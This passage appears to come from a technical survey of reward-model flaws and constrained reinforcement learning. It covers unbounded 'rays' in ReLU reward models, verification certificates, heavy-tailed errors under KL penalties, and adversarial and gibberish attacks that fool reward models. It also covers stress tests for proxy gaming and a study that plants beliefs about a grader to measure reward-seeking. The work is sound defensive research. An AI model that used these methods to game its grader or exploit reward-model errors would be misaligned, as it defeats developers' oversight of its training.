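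The ray test therefore applies to each region. If a region consists of the inputs with $Gx \le h$, and the score there is $v^\top x + a$, then a ray of the region is a direction $d$ with $Gd \le 0$ and $v^\top d > 0$. Because there are finitely many regions, the score is unbounded exactly when at least one region has a ray.

Suppose a reward model sees only the number of laps $x$ that a boat makes, and that people have compared only runs with at most three laps. Two small networks fit their judgments equally well:

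$$r_1(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-3), \qquad r_2(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x-3).$$

For up to three laps, $r_1$ and $r_2$ both give $2x$ points, where $x$ is the number of laps. Beyond that, $r_1$ gives $x + 3$, which keeps rising, while $r_2$ gives $9 - x$, which falls. So only $r_1$ has a ray, but no test on runs of up to three laps can distinguish them.

A network with $N$ ReLU units can have up to $2^N$ combinations of positive and zero units, far too many to check one by one. But far enough along a direction $d$, the slope of the score equals the output at $d$ of the same network with every bias set to zero. For $r_1$ that output is $2x - x = x$, and for $r_2$ it is $2x - 3x = -x$. The score is therefore unbounded exactly when the network without biases gives some direction a positive score. This reduces the problem to a single question, which verification programs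 can answer for small networks but which is still hard for large ones.

### Confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues studied neural network classifiers, which give each possible class a score and convert the scores into probabilities. They proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 100 percent. As the multiplier grows, the scaled input eventually stays in one region where each class's score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the top class and the others keeps growing. The theorem requires that no two classes share the same slopes in any region, which they consider a very weak condition.

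A similar argument works for reward models that use the Bradley–Terry formula, because the formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability. With $r_1$, the predicted probability that people prefer a run of 20 laps to one of three is more than 99.99999 percent, and with $r_2$ the predicted probability of the opposite preference is equally high, though the data support neither prediction.

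Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only moves the effect farther from the training data. Hein and colleagues also show that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to training examples, avoid this by giving all classes nearly equal probability far from the data.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but real inputs are often bounded. Pixel brightness, for instance, lies between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues nevertheless found networks that were highly confident about images of pure noise. They reduced this overconfidence by filling half of each training batch with noise images, altering those images to raise the network's confidence, and training the network to be unsure about the altered images.

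Text is even more restricted, because a language model reads it as tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, up to a maximum length. The number of possible texts is therefore finite, so one of them has the highest score and no sequence of texts can form a ray. The model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, but no text corresponds to those numbers multiplied by a thousand. A ray in the space of these numbers would therefore not show that any actual response gets a huge score. Most language models also contain operations that are not piecewise linear, so the region-by-region test would apply only approximately.

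As in the discounted boat race, though, a finite maximum is not very reassuring. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) puts the number of possible token sequences at more than $10^{2000}$. The highest score among them could be far above what any response deserves.

### A Farkas certificate for each case

Verification programs can prove that a network's output stays within a limit for every input in a given set. They search for a counterexample, and if none exists, they can prove this with Farkas certificates.

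A verifier can check the claim that, under $r_1$, no run of up to ten laps scores 14 or more by searching for a counterexample. Let $q = \text{ReLU}(x-3)$, so the score is $2x - q$. A counterexample would satisfy $0 \le x \le 10$ and $2x - q \ge 14$. The definition of $q$ is not linear, but it becomes linear if the verifier considers the cases $x \le 3$ and $x \ge 3$ separately.

| Case | Constraints added | Combination | Result |
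|---|---|---|---|
| the unit gives zero | $x \le 3$, $q = 0$ | score requirement plus twice $x \le 3$ | $0 \ge 8$ |
| the unit is active | $x \ge 3$, $q = x - 3$ | score requirement plus $x \le 10$ | $0 \ge 1$ |

Both cases are impossible, so the claim is true. In a larger network, the verifier may have to split each case again on another unit, which produces a tree. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) store this tree as the proof, with a Farkas certificate at the end of every branch. A simple program checks that the splits cover every possibility and that each certificate gives a contradiction.

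This example doesn't need the split, since $q \ge x - 3$ holds in both cases and is enough for a contradiction. In larger networks, the linear constraints alone often allow combinations of values that the network could never produce. Verifiers then have to split into cases, and the number of cases can double with every unit. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so if every true claim had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

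Isac and colleagues tested the method on 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The proofs for the 113 claims that the verifier judged true had more than 1.46 million branch ends in total. The checker rejected 77 of these branch ends, probably because of rounding errors, but a slower, more exact solver confirmed that all 77 cases were impossible.

The proofs can be very long. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, report an average of 302,021 certificates per proof for the same collision-avoidance networks, which have only 300 ReLU units each. Many of these certificates prove intermediate limits on individual units that the final contradictions don't need. The new method traces which limits each contradiction depends on, then drops more limits where looser ones would still produce a contradiction. For example, in the first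 row of the table above, relaxing $x \le 3$ to $x \le 6$ would still leave $0 \ge 2$. The method reduced the average to 52,890 certificates and the time to check a proof from 66 seconds to 8.

Memory and time still limit the method. Without the reduction, 57 of 180 queries exceeded the 16-gigabyte memory limit. With dependency tracing alone, none did, but 29 exceeded the five-hour time limit. The largest network tested had 1,750 ReLU units, whereas the language reward models discussed below have billions of weights.

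### What a certificate could prove about a reward model

A developer with a small enough reward model could certify an upper bound on its score over a specified set of inputs. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives a suitable form for the certificate. Let $v$ contain the input and the values of all the units, let $Av \le b$ be the constraints in one case, and let $c^\top v$ be the score. If there are multipliers $y \ge 0$ with

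$$A^\top y = c \quad \text{and} \quad b^\top y \le \tau,$$

then the score in that case is at most $\tau$. If every case has such a certificate, $\tau$ is an upper bound for the whole set. The checker can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. One could treat the difference between two scores in the same way, to prove that no rewording from a given list lifts a bad response above a good one.

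For text, the developer would have to choose the set carefully. The easiest set for a verifier to handle is a box around the numbers that represent a response, but most points in the box don't correspond to any text. The bound would hold for every real text in the box, but it might be much higher than any of their scores.

A certificate cannot prove that a score is deserved. $r_1$ gives a run of ten laps at most 13 points, by the same reasoning as in the table. If the judges would have objected to anyone circling ten times, 13 points would be far too many, but the certificate would still be valid.

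### When errors have heavy tails

A very high score matters less if the trained model never produces the response that gets it. That is one purpose of the penalty for moving away from the original language model, which is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

where $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the probabilities that the new policy and the original model give to response $y$. The hope is that a policy close to the original will keep to responses that the reward model scores accurately.

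Kwa and colleagues show when a limit on KL divergence from the original model fails to bound the average proxy reward. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every $a > 0$, the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$. They prove that if the original model's proxy reward is heavy-tailed and has a finite average, then for any reward target and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average proxy reward above the target and a KL divergence below the limit.

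The policy in the proof behaves like the original model, except that it produces responses scoring above a threshold $t$ with probability $c/t$. Those responses add at least about $c$ to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr_Q(U > t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the penalty shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. The table gives the penalty for raising the average reward by at least about 10 points, for heavy and light tails.

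| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it | KL if the tail is $t^{-3}$ | KL if the tail is $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

This is the statistical counterpart of a ray, because the proxy reward can rise without limit while the KL penalty meant to stop it stays close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence approaches zero gains no true value in the limit, so the extra reward comes entirely from error.

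The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to raise both the reward and the KL divergence, which could also raise the true value. They are more worried about a fixed cap on the divergence. Under a cap, a policy can raise its score by making its rare errors more extreme, and reduce its divergence by letting the quality of its ordinary responses decline. Also, because the number of texts is finite, a text reward can be only approximately heavy-tailed, up to its highest score.

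If the true value and the error are both light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty. This can fail when the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward model makes large errors on responses of middling value and none on the rest. Selecting for very high scores then mostly picks out middling responses whose errors raised their scores, even though both tails are light.

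To test whether real reward models give heavy-tailed or light-tailed scores, they scored tens of thousands of sampled texts with two open models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored only about two points above average, and the original language model would almost never write it. A policy that used it 1 percent of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03 points and have a KL divergence of about 13 from the original model.

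Light tails make the theorem less relevant to those two models but don't make them safe. Kwa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which long training against a reward model lowered the true reward. They suggest that errors and true value depend on each other in practice, as in their example.

### Adversarial searches in 2025 and 2026

Later searches found much larger errors. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. Strong disagreement suggests that a response is unlike the training data, and in their tests such responses were usually also bad. They attacked three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Human judges confirmed that the attack succeeded in 79 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. Two simpler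 methods succeeded in 13 to 24 percent.

These responses were still more or less readable. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, instead trained a language model to produce meaningless strings with high scores. Across two reward models and two versions of the attack, 93 to 100 percent of the strings scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. One of the reward models ranked first on a public benchmark. In the stronger attack on that model, the gibberish averaged 43.8 points, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers.

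High scores for gibberish don't show that the reward is heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense. Their theorem depends on how high a response scores relative to how improbable it is, and an ordinary language model would almost never write these strings. Zhang and colleagues ran their search without a KL penalty, and a penalty might have outweighed the high reward for the gibberish.

Retraining the reward model on the adversarial responses helps. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each marking an ordinary response as better than an adversarial one, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a conventional one. The reward model's score on a standard benchmark barely changed, from 83.3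 to 84.0, so the improvement would not have shown up on the benchmark.

The procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary training, and adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar. The search also misses any bad response that both reward models score highly. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) likewise found that adversarial training made reward models harder to exploit, and that combining training methods could protect against more kinds of attack than any single method. Zhang and colleagues leave retraining on gibberish to future work.

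### Stress tests for evaluators

A stress test makes a planned change to an ordinary response and checks whether the score changes as it should, whereas an adversarial search looks for the worst response it can find. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma use such changes to distinguish score gains due to content from those due to, say, formatting or a bug in a physics simulator. They report that in reinforcement learning, 78.4 percent of the episodes their method flagged were real cases of gaming, and that it caught 81.7 percent of all cases. An earlier version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), gives identical figures for a set of six detectors, some of which compare the proxy with the true reward, so it is hard to tell how much of the performance comes from the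 stress test.

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five process reward models for mathematics. They altered 4,687 solutions in three ways that should not affect their correctness: adding steps that repeat earlier ones, reordering independent steps, and adding phrases such as "clearly". Human reviewers checked 500 of the altered solutions and found that about 11 percent of the reorderings had damaged the reasoning. The researchers excluded such cases.

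The effect of repetition depends on how the model combines the scores for individual steps. If it adds them up, repetition can create a reward cycle. If it averages them, adding $m$ steps with average score $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ to $k$ steps with average score $\bar r$ changes the total by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r).$$

Averaging step scores removes the unbounded ray, but padding a solution with repeated steps can still raise its score. Suppose a solution has five steps that average 0.6, and each repeated step scores 0.8. Adding five repeated steps raises the solution's score to 0.7, and adding more can never raise it above 0.8.

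The weaknesses differed between models. With one model, repetition raised the score by more than 10 percent for 47.6 percent of solutions. This happened for only 11.8 percent with another model, which was more sensitive to reordering. A third model's scores hardly changed under any of the alterations, but their correlation with correctness was only 0.10 even before the alterations, so stability alone is a poor sign of quality.

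Shihab and colleagues also tried three defences on one of the models. The most balanced one used the lower of the reward model's score and a second model's score, and it separated altered from unaltered solutions only moderately well (0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Another defence, flagging unusual scores, caught almost none of the altered solutions, because their scores were within the normal range. A certified upper bound would have missed them for the same reason.

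Some changes to a response ought to lower its score. *RubricRobustness*, a tool for testing AI graders that follow a list of criteria, reverses the meaning of statements, removes parts of an answer or pads it with irrelevant text. A developer needs both kinds of test, because a model that gave every response the same score would pass every test in which the score should not change.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

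When a search finds a terrible response with a high score, anyone can confirm the flaw by reading the response and running the reward model on it. Finding nothing doesn't show that the reward model is sound, because the search may have been too weak.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, random gibberish averaged −3.4 points on the top-ranked reward model and never beat GPT-5's answer, so a developer who tried only random strings would have found no problem. A search limited to shorter strings would also have been too weak in one of the attacks. The successful strings were about 2,048 tokens long, and they scored below the average for GPT-5's answers when cut to 1,792 tokens or fewer.

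If 30,000 random samples contain no failure, one can be 95 percent confident that failures make up less than about 1 in 10,000 responses from the same source. That bound does not carry over to the trained policy, because training is meant to change the source. In the heavy-tailed example above with a threshold of 10,000, the original model produces the responses that the policy exploits about once in $10^{12}$ attempts, so 30,000 samples from the original model would almost certainly contain none.

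A certificate covers every input in its set, including those nobody thought to try. For reward models too large to certify, a developer can still measure how well a search works by planting known flaws in a copy of the model and counting how many the search finds. If it misses most of them, its failure to find flaws in the original model is only weak evidence that there are none. That evidence is stronger if the search finds all the planted flaws, but only for flaws similar to them.

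## Constraints and multipliers when the policy is a neural network

In most current agents the policy is a neural network, and developers impose requirements on it during training because nobody could write out its linear program. The reward function and the map from the network's weights to its behaviour can both be nonlinear, but only the latter causes problems for constraints.

A neural reward model's score can change in complicated ways as the response changes, which makes the highest-scoring response hard to find. But the expected return is still linear in the counts $x$, because each $r(s,a)$ is a single number, however complicated its calculation.

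Averaging the weights of two networks, by contrast, doesn't average their behaviour. Suppose a boat's network has a single weight $\theta$ and cannot distinguish the start from the lagoon. In either place, it chooses the lagoon (detouring from the start, or circling if already there) with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and otherwise heads for the finish. As $\theta$ varies, the boat's occupancy measures trace only a curve through the triangle of feasible counts.

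In the boat example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cap of two expected discounted laps, the best policy scores about 11.80 by sending 2 percent of boats to circle forever. The one-weight network has to use $p \approx 0.74$, which scores 11.73. If the developer charges a fine per lap instead of imposing the cap, the network's best setting is $p = 0$ or $p = 1$ whatever the fine, so no fine leads training to $p \approx 0.74$.

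### Zero duality gap over all policies

Training methods usually handle a requirement by giving it a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which works like a fine. For a cap $c$ on laps, the agent maximises its return minus $\lambda\,(\text{laps} - c)$. For every $\lambda$, the maximum is an upper bound on the best return under the cap. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest bound. The duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best return under the cap. For the one-weight boat, the lowest bound is 11.80 and the gap is about 0.07.

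Paternain, Chamon and colleagues prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the duality gap is zero when the search covers all policies. For a problem as small as the boat race, this is ordinary linear programming duality, but the theorem also covers continuous states and actions, such as a boat's position and rudder angle. It requires a discount factor below 1, bounded rewards, and some policy that meets every requirement by some margin (Slater's condition). The rewards don't have to be linear in the state, so a neural reward model qualifies if its scores are bounded.

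The proof starts with two policies, each the best for a different set of limits. Because the set of occupancy measures is convex, some policy has the average of their two occupancy measures. That policy meets the average of the two sets of limits and earns the average of the two returns. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limits, and by a standard theorem, concavity and Slater's condition together rule out a duality gap.

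No real network can produce every policy exactly. Suppose that for any policy, some setting of the weights comes within $\epsilon$ of it, where $\epsilon$ is the total difference in action probabilities in the worst state. Paternain and colleagues show that the dual value then falls short of the best return over all policies by at most

$$\big(B_0 + B\,\lVert \lambda_\epsilon \rVert_1\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

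Here $B_0$ bounds the main reward, $B$ bounds the rewards in the requirements, and $\lambda_\epsilon$ contains the multipliers of a slightly stricter problem. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the fraction is 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1 at $\gamma = 0.999$, so an agent that plans further ahead needs a more flexible network. The bound is also weak when the requirements nearly conflict, because the multipliers are then large.

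In their experiment, an agent crossed a grid by one of two bridges and had to avoid the unsafe one with 99 percent probability. The gap effectively vanished when an exact shortest-path algorithm found the best policy for each multiplier. It shrank more slowly, and only to near zero, when a single step of ordinary policy training replaced the algorithm. The gap grew when the researchers forced the policy to treat neighbouring squares alike, and with the coarsest grouping the agent couldn't learn the task. The researchers acknowledge that many networks in use cannot approximate every policy, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance.

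### A gap that a better network cannot close

Developers rarely know exactly how an agent's environment will respond to its actions, so they may want the constraints on the agent to hold under every model of the environment in a plausible range. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* that a duality gap can then appear even if the network can represent any policy that depends on the current state.

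Their example has two states, which could be a harbour and an outer buoy. A patrol boat earns a point for each step it starts in the harbour, but it must also visit the buoy. Whenever it sets out, it reaches the buoy with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75 and otherwise stays in the harbour. It always returns from the buoy. The worst case for the visiting requirement is a probability of 0.25, while the worst case for points is 0.75, because the boat then leaves the harbour more often. The probability cannot have both values, but the robust problem guards against each separately.

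With $\gamma = 0.5$, a policy that guarantees $v$ discounted visits guarantees $(2-v)/(1+v)$ points. A boat that never sets out guarantees no visits and 2 points. One that sets out at every chance guarantees 2/9 of a visit and about 1.45 points. If the requirement is 1/9 of a visit, the best policy guarantees 1.70 points. The dual value lies on the straight line between the two extremes, at about 1.73, so the gap is about 0.03. (The paper's own numbers require a whole discounted visit, which no policy can guarantee, but its formulas give this gap at 1/9.)

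The gap would close if the boat tossed a coin once, before its first step, to decide whether always to set out or never to. It would then guarantee 1/9 of a visit and 1.73 points on average. A policy that randomises at every step can match the coin toss's counts when the probability of getting out is known. It can't match them for every possible probability at once, as it would have to when the probability is unknown. Ma and colleagues note that an earlier proof of strong duality uses a different set of policies, and that methods with multipliers might converge despite the gap. Their own method avoids multipliers by updating the policy to reduce a violation whenever there is one, and otherwise to increase the reward.

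### Reading a growing multiplier

Training with multipliers alternates between improving the policy and updating each multiplier by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta \times \text{violation}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and the violation is negative if the policy meets the requirement with room to spare.

In the earlier example, the organisers wanted at least half of all runs to go straight to the finish and at least 60 percent to visit the lagoon. These shares add up to 1.1, which is 0.1 more than is possible, so the sum of the two multipliers rises by at least $0.1\eta$ at every update. If training finds the best policy each time, both multipliers eventually grow at the same average rate, which matches their equal weights in the Farkas certificate. Their endless growth during training corresponds to a dual ray.

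*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) uses a bound from earlier work that can help a developer judge whether a multiplier is too large. If some policy satisfies a single requirement with margin $\xi$, the optimal multiplier is at most the best constrained return minus that policy's return, divided by $\xi$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cap of two laps, racing straight to the finish satisfies the cap with a margin of 2 and earns 10, so the multiplier is at most $(11.80 - 10)/2 = 0.90$, which equals the shadow price found earlier. The best constrained return is usually unknown, but substituting any upper limit on it also gives a valid bound. If a multiplier keeps climbing past such a bound, an impossible requirement cannot be the cause, because a policy that meets the requirement is already known.

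One such cause is a weak optimiser. Suppose the organisers require at least two laps, but the agent never discovers the lagoon during training. It completes no laps, so the multiplier rises by $2\eta$ at every update, even though the requirement is feasible. Raising the reward for a lap doesn't help, because the agent never completes one and so never receives the reward.

Errors in measuring the violation could also raise the multiplier when the policy is behaving well, for example if a cost model scores harmless responses as harmful. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, examined a cost model for language model responses that made this error. It reacted more to words such as "dangerous" than to meaning, and it rated a reply advising someone to call a locksmith as unsafe.

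Random errors have a milder effect. They would average out, except that the multiplier cannot go below zero. Suppose a policy meets a requirement with 0.5 to spare, but each estimate of the violation has a standard deviation of 10. If $\eta = 0.1$ and the policy doesn't react to the penalty, the multiplier averages between 9 and 10, although its correct value is zero.

Finally, the updates can be unstable even when a solution exists. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives a simple problem in which the policy's variables and the multipliers spiral away from the solution. Each update multiplies their distance from it by $\sqrt{1+a^2}$, where $a$ is the step size times the strength of the coupling between the variables and the multipliers. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. With $a =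 0.1$, the distance doubles about every 140 updates.

| Cause | Likely pattern in the multiplier | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| conflicting requirements | steady climb | certificate from a simplified model |
| weak optimiser | steady climb | start from a policy known to comply |
| biased cost estimates | steady climb | people score a sample of behaviour |
| random errors | hovers above its correct value | larger samples |
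| unstable updates | widening swings | smaller steps, or a different update rule |

The patterns in the table are inferences from these simple cases, and a real run could show several of them at once. Three of the five causes look the same from the multiplier alone.

### Letting requirements give way during training

When requirements conflict, ordinary multipliers never converge. In *Resilient Constrained Learning*, Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023) use an elastic relaxation during training: they relax each requirement by a slack $u_i$, with a penalty $h(u)$, and find the slack and the network's weights together.

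At the solution, the rate at which the penalty $h(u)$ grows with a requirement's slack $u_i$ equals that requirement's multiplier $\lambda_i$, so $\partial h/\partial u_i = \lambda_i$. If the penalty is quadratic, $h(u) = \tfrac{k}{2}\sum_i u_i^2$, the slack is $\lambda_i/k$, which is proportional to the multiplier. With other penalties, the slack need not be proportional to the multiplier.

The table applies the quadratic cost to the organisers' two conflicting demands, with $\gamma = 0.95$.

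| $k$ | Boats entering the lagoon | Racing requirement: slack, multiplier | Lagoon requirement: slack, multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.5% | 0.095, 9.5 | 0.005, 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 55.5% | 0.055, 54.5 | 0.045, 45.5 |
| 10,000 | 55.0% | 0.050, 504.5 | 0.050, 495.5 |

The multipliers are now finite, and the slacks measure how far each requirement is relaxed. Because the penalty per unit rises with the amount of slack, the two requirements share the shortfall of 0.1 almost equally. If the penalty were instead fixed at more than 9 points per unit, the whole shortfall would fall on the racing requirement.

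The method relaxes the racing requirement more in every row because the reward favours circling. Hounie and colleagues intend this, since they think a requirement that reduces performance more should be relaxed more. But if the reward is misspecified, a designer may have added the requirement to stop the behaviour the reward favours, and the method would relax that requirement most. The slack is still useful for diagnosis if someone reviews it before accepting the relaxed policy.

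*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) extends the method to agents whose original limits may be infeasible. The extension needs strong duality only for the relaxed problem, which is a much weaker condition. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) shows that capping a multiplier has the same effect as allowing slack with a fixed penalty per unit. Developers who cap multipliers to keep training stable may therefore be relaxing their requirements unintentionally.

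### Constrained training of language models

Developers often train language models on several reward models at once, each for a different aspect of quality, and have to choose how to weight them. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) observe that each reward model is a useful proxy only up to a certain score, and that this limit depends on how the reward models correlate. They constrain training so that no score passes its limit, and replace the fixed weights with the constraints' multipliers, which change during training. Developers could also read the multipliers as a sign of which scores are pushing hardest against their limits.

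In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that this keeps the policy close to the initial model, so it misses good responses further away. They instead penalise only tokens that the reward model's training data doesn't support. In their tests, the reward model picked the better of two responses 76 percent of the time when the responses used only supported tokens, and 58 percent when they didn't.

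Safe RLHF, a more common use of constraints, maximises a helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score below a limit. Li and colleagues show that, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, this problem too is concave in the probabilities of responses but not in the network's weights. Each set of multipliers has a single best policy with an explicit formula, but training has to approximate that policy step by step because the problem is not concave in the weights.

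A common objection is that the guarantees hold only on average. The boat race with a cap of two laps illustrates the problem. Suppose training finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every round. When the multiplier is below 0.90 points per lap, every boat circles and the multiplier rises by $97\eta$. When it is above 0.90, every boat races and the multiplier falls by $2\eta$. Boats therefore circle in about one round out of 50, and the average over all rounds is two laps, as required. But the developer deploys only one policy, probably the last, and under that policy either every boat races or every boat circles.

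Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, describe the general limitation that these methods cannot guarantee a feasible result without choosing at random among the policies from all rounds. For large language models, that would mean storing many versions of the model. Li and colleagues instead predict each update's effect and correct for it, which damps the spiral. They prove that the last policy converges to the solution if training can choose any response probabilities, and to a point near the solution if the policy is a neural network.

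Pandit and colleagues replace the changing multiplier with a fixed $\lambda$ and subtract the penalty $\lambda \max(0, \text{average cost} - \text{limit})$. In the boat race, any $\lambda$ above 0.90 makes the 2 percent mixture the unique best policy, which an ordinary fine per lap cannot do. Their guarantee requires $\lambda$ to be large relative to the biggest possible reward and the tolerated violation. In practice they use a moderate value without calculating that threshold.

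This removes the average over training rounds but not the average over behaviour. Two percent of the boats still circle forever, and Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method also enforces safety only in expectation. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) replaces the average with a separate constraint for each training example, and relaxes these constraints with a quadratic penalty. A very large multiplier might then indicate that an example conflicts with the others or is mislabelled.

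Constraints are harder to satisfy all at once when there are many of them. Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, require every layer of a language model to reduce the expected error. Under their theory, each constraint nearly holds with high probability, but they warn that all of them may be unlikely to hold together. If each of 24 constraints held independently with probability 0.95, all 24 would hold with probability of about 0.29.

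### When "infeasible" means that training failed

A linear programming solver that reports infeasibility can supply a certificate that proves it. Solvers for nonlinear problems generally cannot, since they start from some point, move towards feasibility and may get stuck. Chinneck adapted the deletion filter to such problems and called its output a minimal intractable subsystem, meaning a minimal set of constraints for which a particular solver finds no feasible point from a given starting point and with given settings. The constraints may really conflict, or the solver may have started from a bad point.

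For example, suppose the one-weight boat's only requirement is to complete at least two laps, and training starts at $\theta = -10$. The boat chooses the lagoon about once in 22,000 decisions, and the slope of the expected number of laps with respect to $\theta$ is about $4 \times 10^{-9}$. Training by small uphill steps barely changes $\theta$, so the requirement would form a minimal intractable subsystem by itself. If training starts at $\theta = 0$ instead, the slope is large enough for it to reach two laps.

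One could apply the deletion filter to an agent by dropping each requirement in turn, retraining, and checking whether the agent now meets the rest. This is an extrapolation from solver practice. One obstacle is the amount of training, since each deletion takes at least one run. With 100 requirements and five attempts at each, the filter needs 500 runs. Starting each run from the previous policy could save time, but the result would then apply to a different starting point.

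The other obstacle is more serious. In a linear program, removing a constraint never turns a feasible problem into an infeasible one. But removing a constraint can make training fail if the agent needed it to find the right behaviour. Suppose the organisers impose three requirements:

- visits: at least 10 percent of boats enter the lagoon,
- laps: at least two on average,
- fuel: a limit too low for two laps.

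The real conflict is between laps and fuel. Assume that agents discover circling only if the visits requirement pays them to enter the lagoon. In the order above, the filter runs as follows:

- Without visits, training fails, so visits stays out.
- Without laps, only fuel remains and training succeeds, so laps goes back.
- Without fuel, only laps remains. Training fails because no boat finds the lagoon, so fuel stays out.

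The filter returns {laps}, which suggests that two laps are impossible. If it removes the fuel constraint first, training succeeds on visits and laps, so the filter restores fuel and ends with the correct answer, {laps, fuel}. With an exact solver, changing the order could change which conflict the filter returns, but the conflict would always be real.

### What repeated runs can establish

A single successful run shows that the requirements are compatible, if the developer measures the costs accurately on fresh data. Failed runs are much weaker evidence that the requirements conflict. After ten independent failures, the developer can be 95 percent confident that this training procedure succeeds less than 26 percent of the time. That bound doesn't apply to a different network, starting point or algorithm, and it doesn't show that no suitable policy exists.

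Repeating training runs makes the deletion filter more reliable. Suppose training succeeds 90 percent of the time when requirements are compatible, and a real conflict involves five requirements. With one run per test, the filter has a 10 percent chance of wrongly discarding each of the five, so it keeps them all only 59 percent of the time. With three runs per test, and a test counted as successful if any run succeeds, it keeps all five 99.5 percent of the time. This works only if the failures are independent. More runs don't help when every run fails for the same reason, as with the undiscovered lagoon.

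Comparing success rates can also show that a requirement matters. If all ten training runs fail with the fuel limit and nine out of ten succeed without it, the limit almost certainly contributes to the failures. It may conflict with another requirement, or it may only make good behaviour harder to find.

Large multipliers do not prove that the constraints conflict either. A proof must show that no policy can reach the combined total that the constraints require when weighted by their multipliers. A trained policy's failure to reach that total is not enough, because a better policy may exist. A developer who needs proof could build a simplified model small enough for an exact certificate of infeasibility, as long as every behaviour available to the real agent has a counterpart in the model.

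### The reward and the learned goal

If the requirements are compatible, training converges and the agent meets every limit, the developer knows that the agent's behaviour scored well in training, but not what the agent learned to pursue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Checking that reward for rays, conflicts or wrong weights would have found nothing, because the reward correctly described the task.

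The goal they study is pleasing the grader, the program or model that scores an agent's outputs. When the grader rewards what the developer intended, an agent that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues the developer's intentions. Both would also receive the same training rewards, so developers couldn't use those rewards to distinguish them.

To separate them, Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes about the grader. They train one copy of it on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, according to which the grader rewards a feature $f$ and the developer prefers the opposite. A second copy reads documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

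$$\text{rate of } f \text{ if the grader likes } f \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ if the developer likes } f.$$

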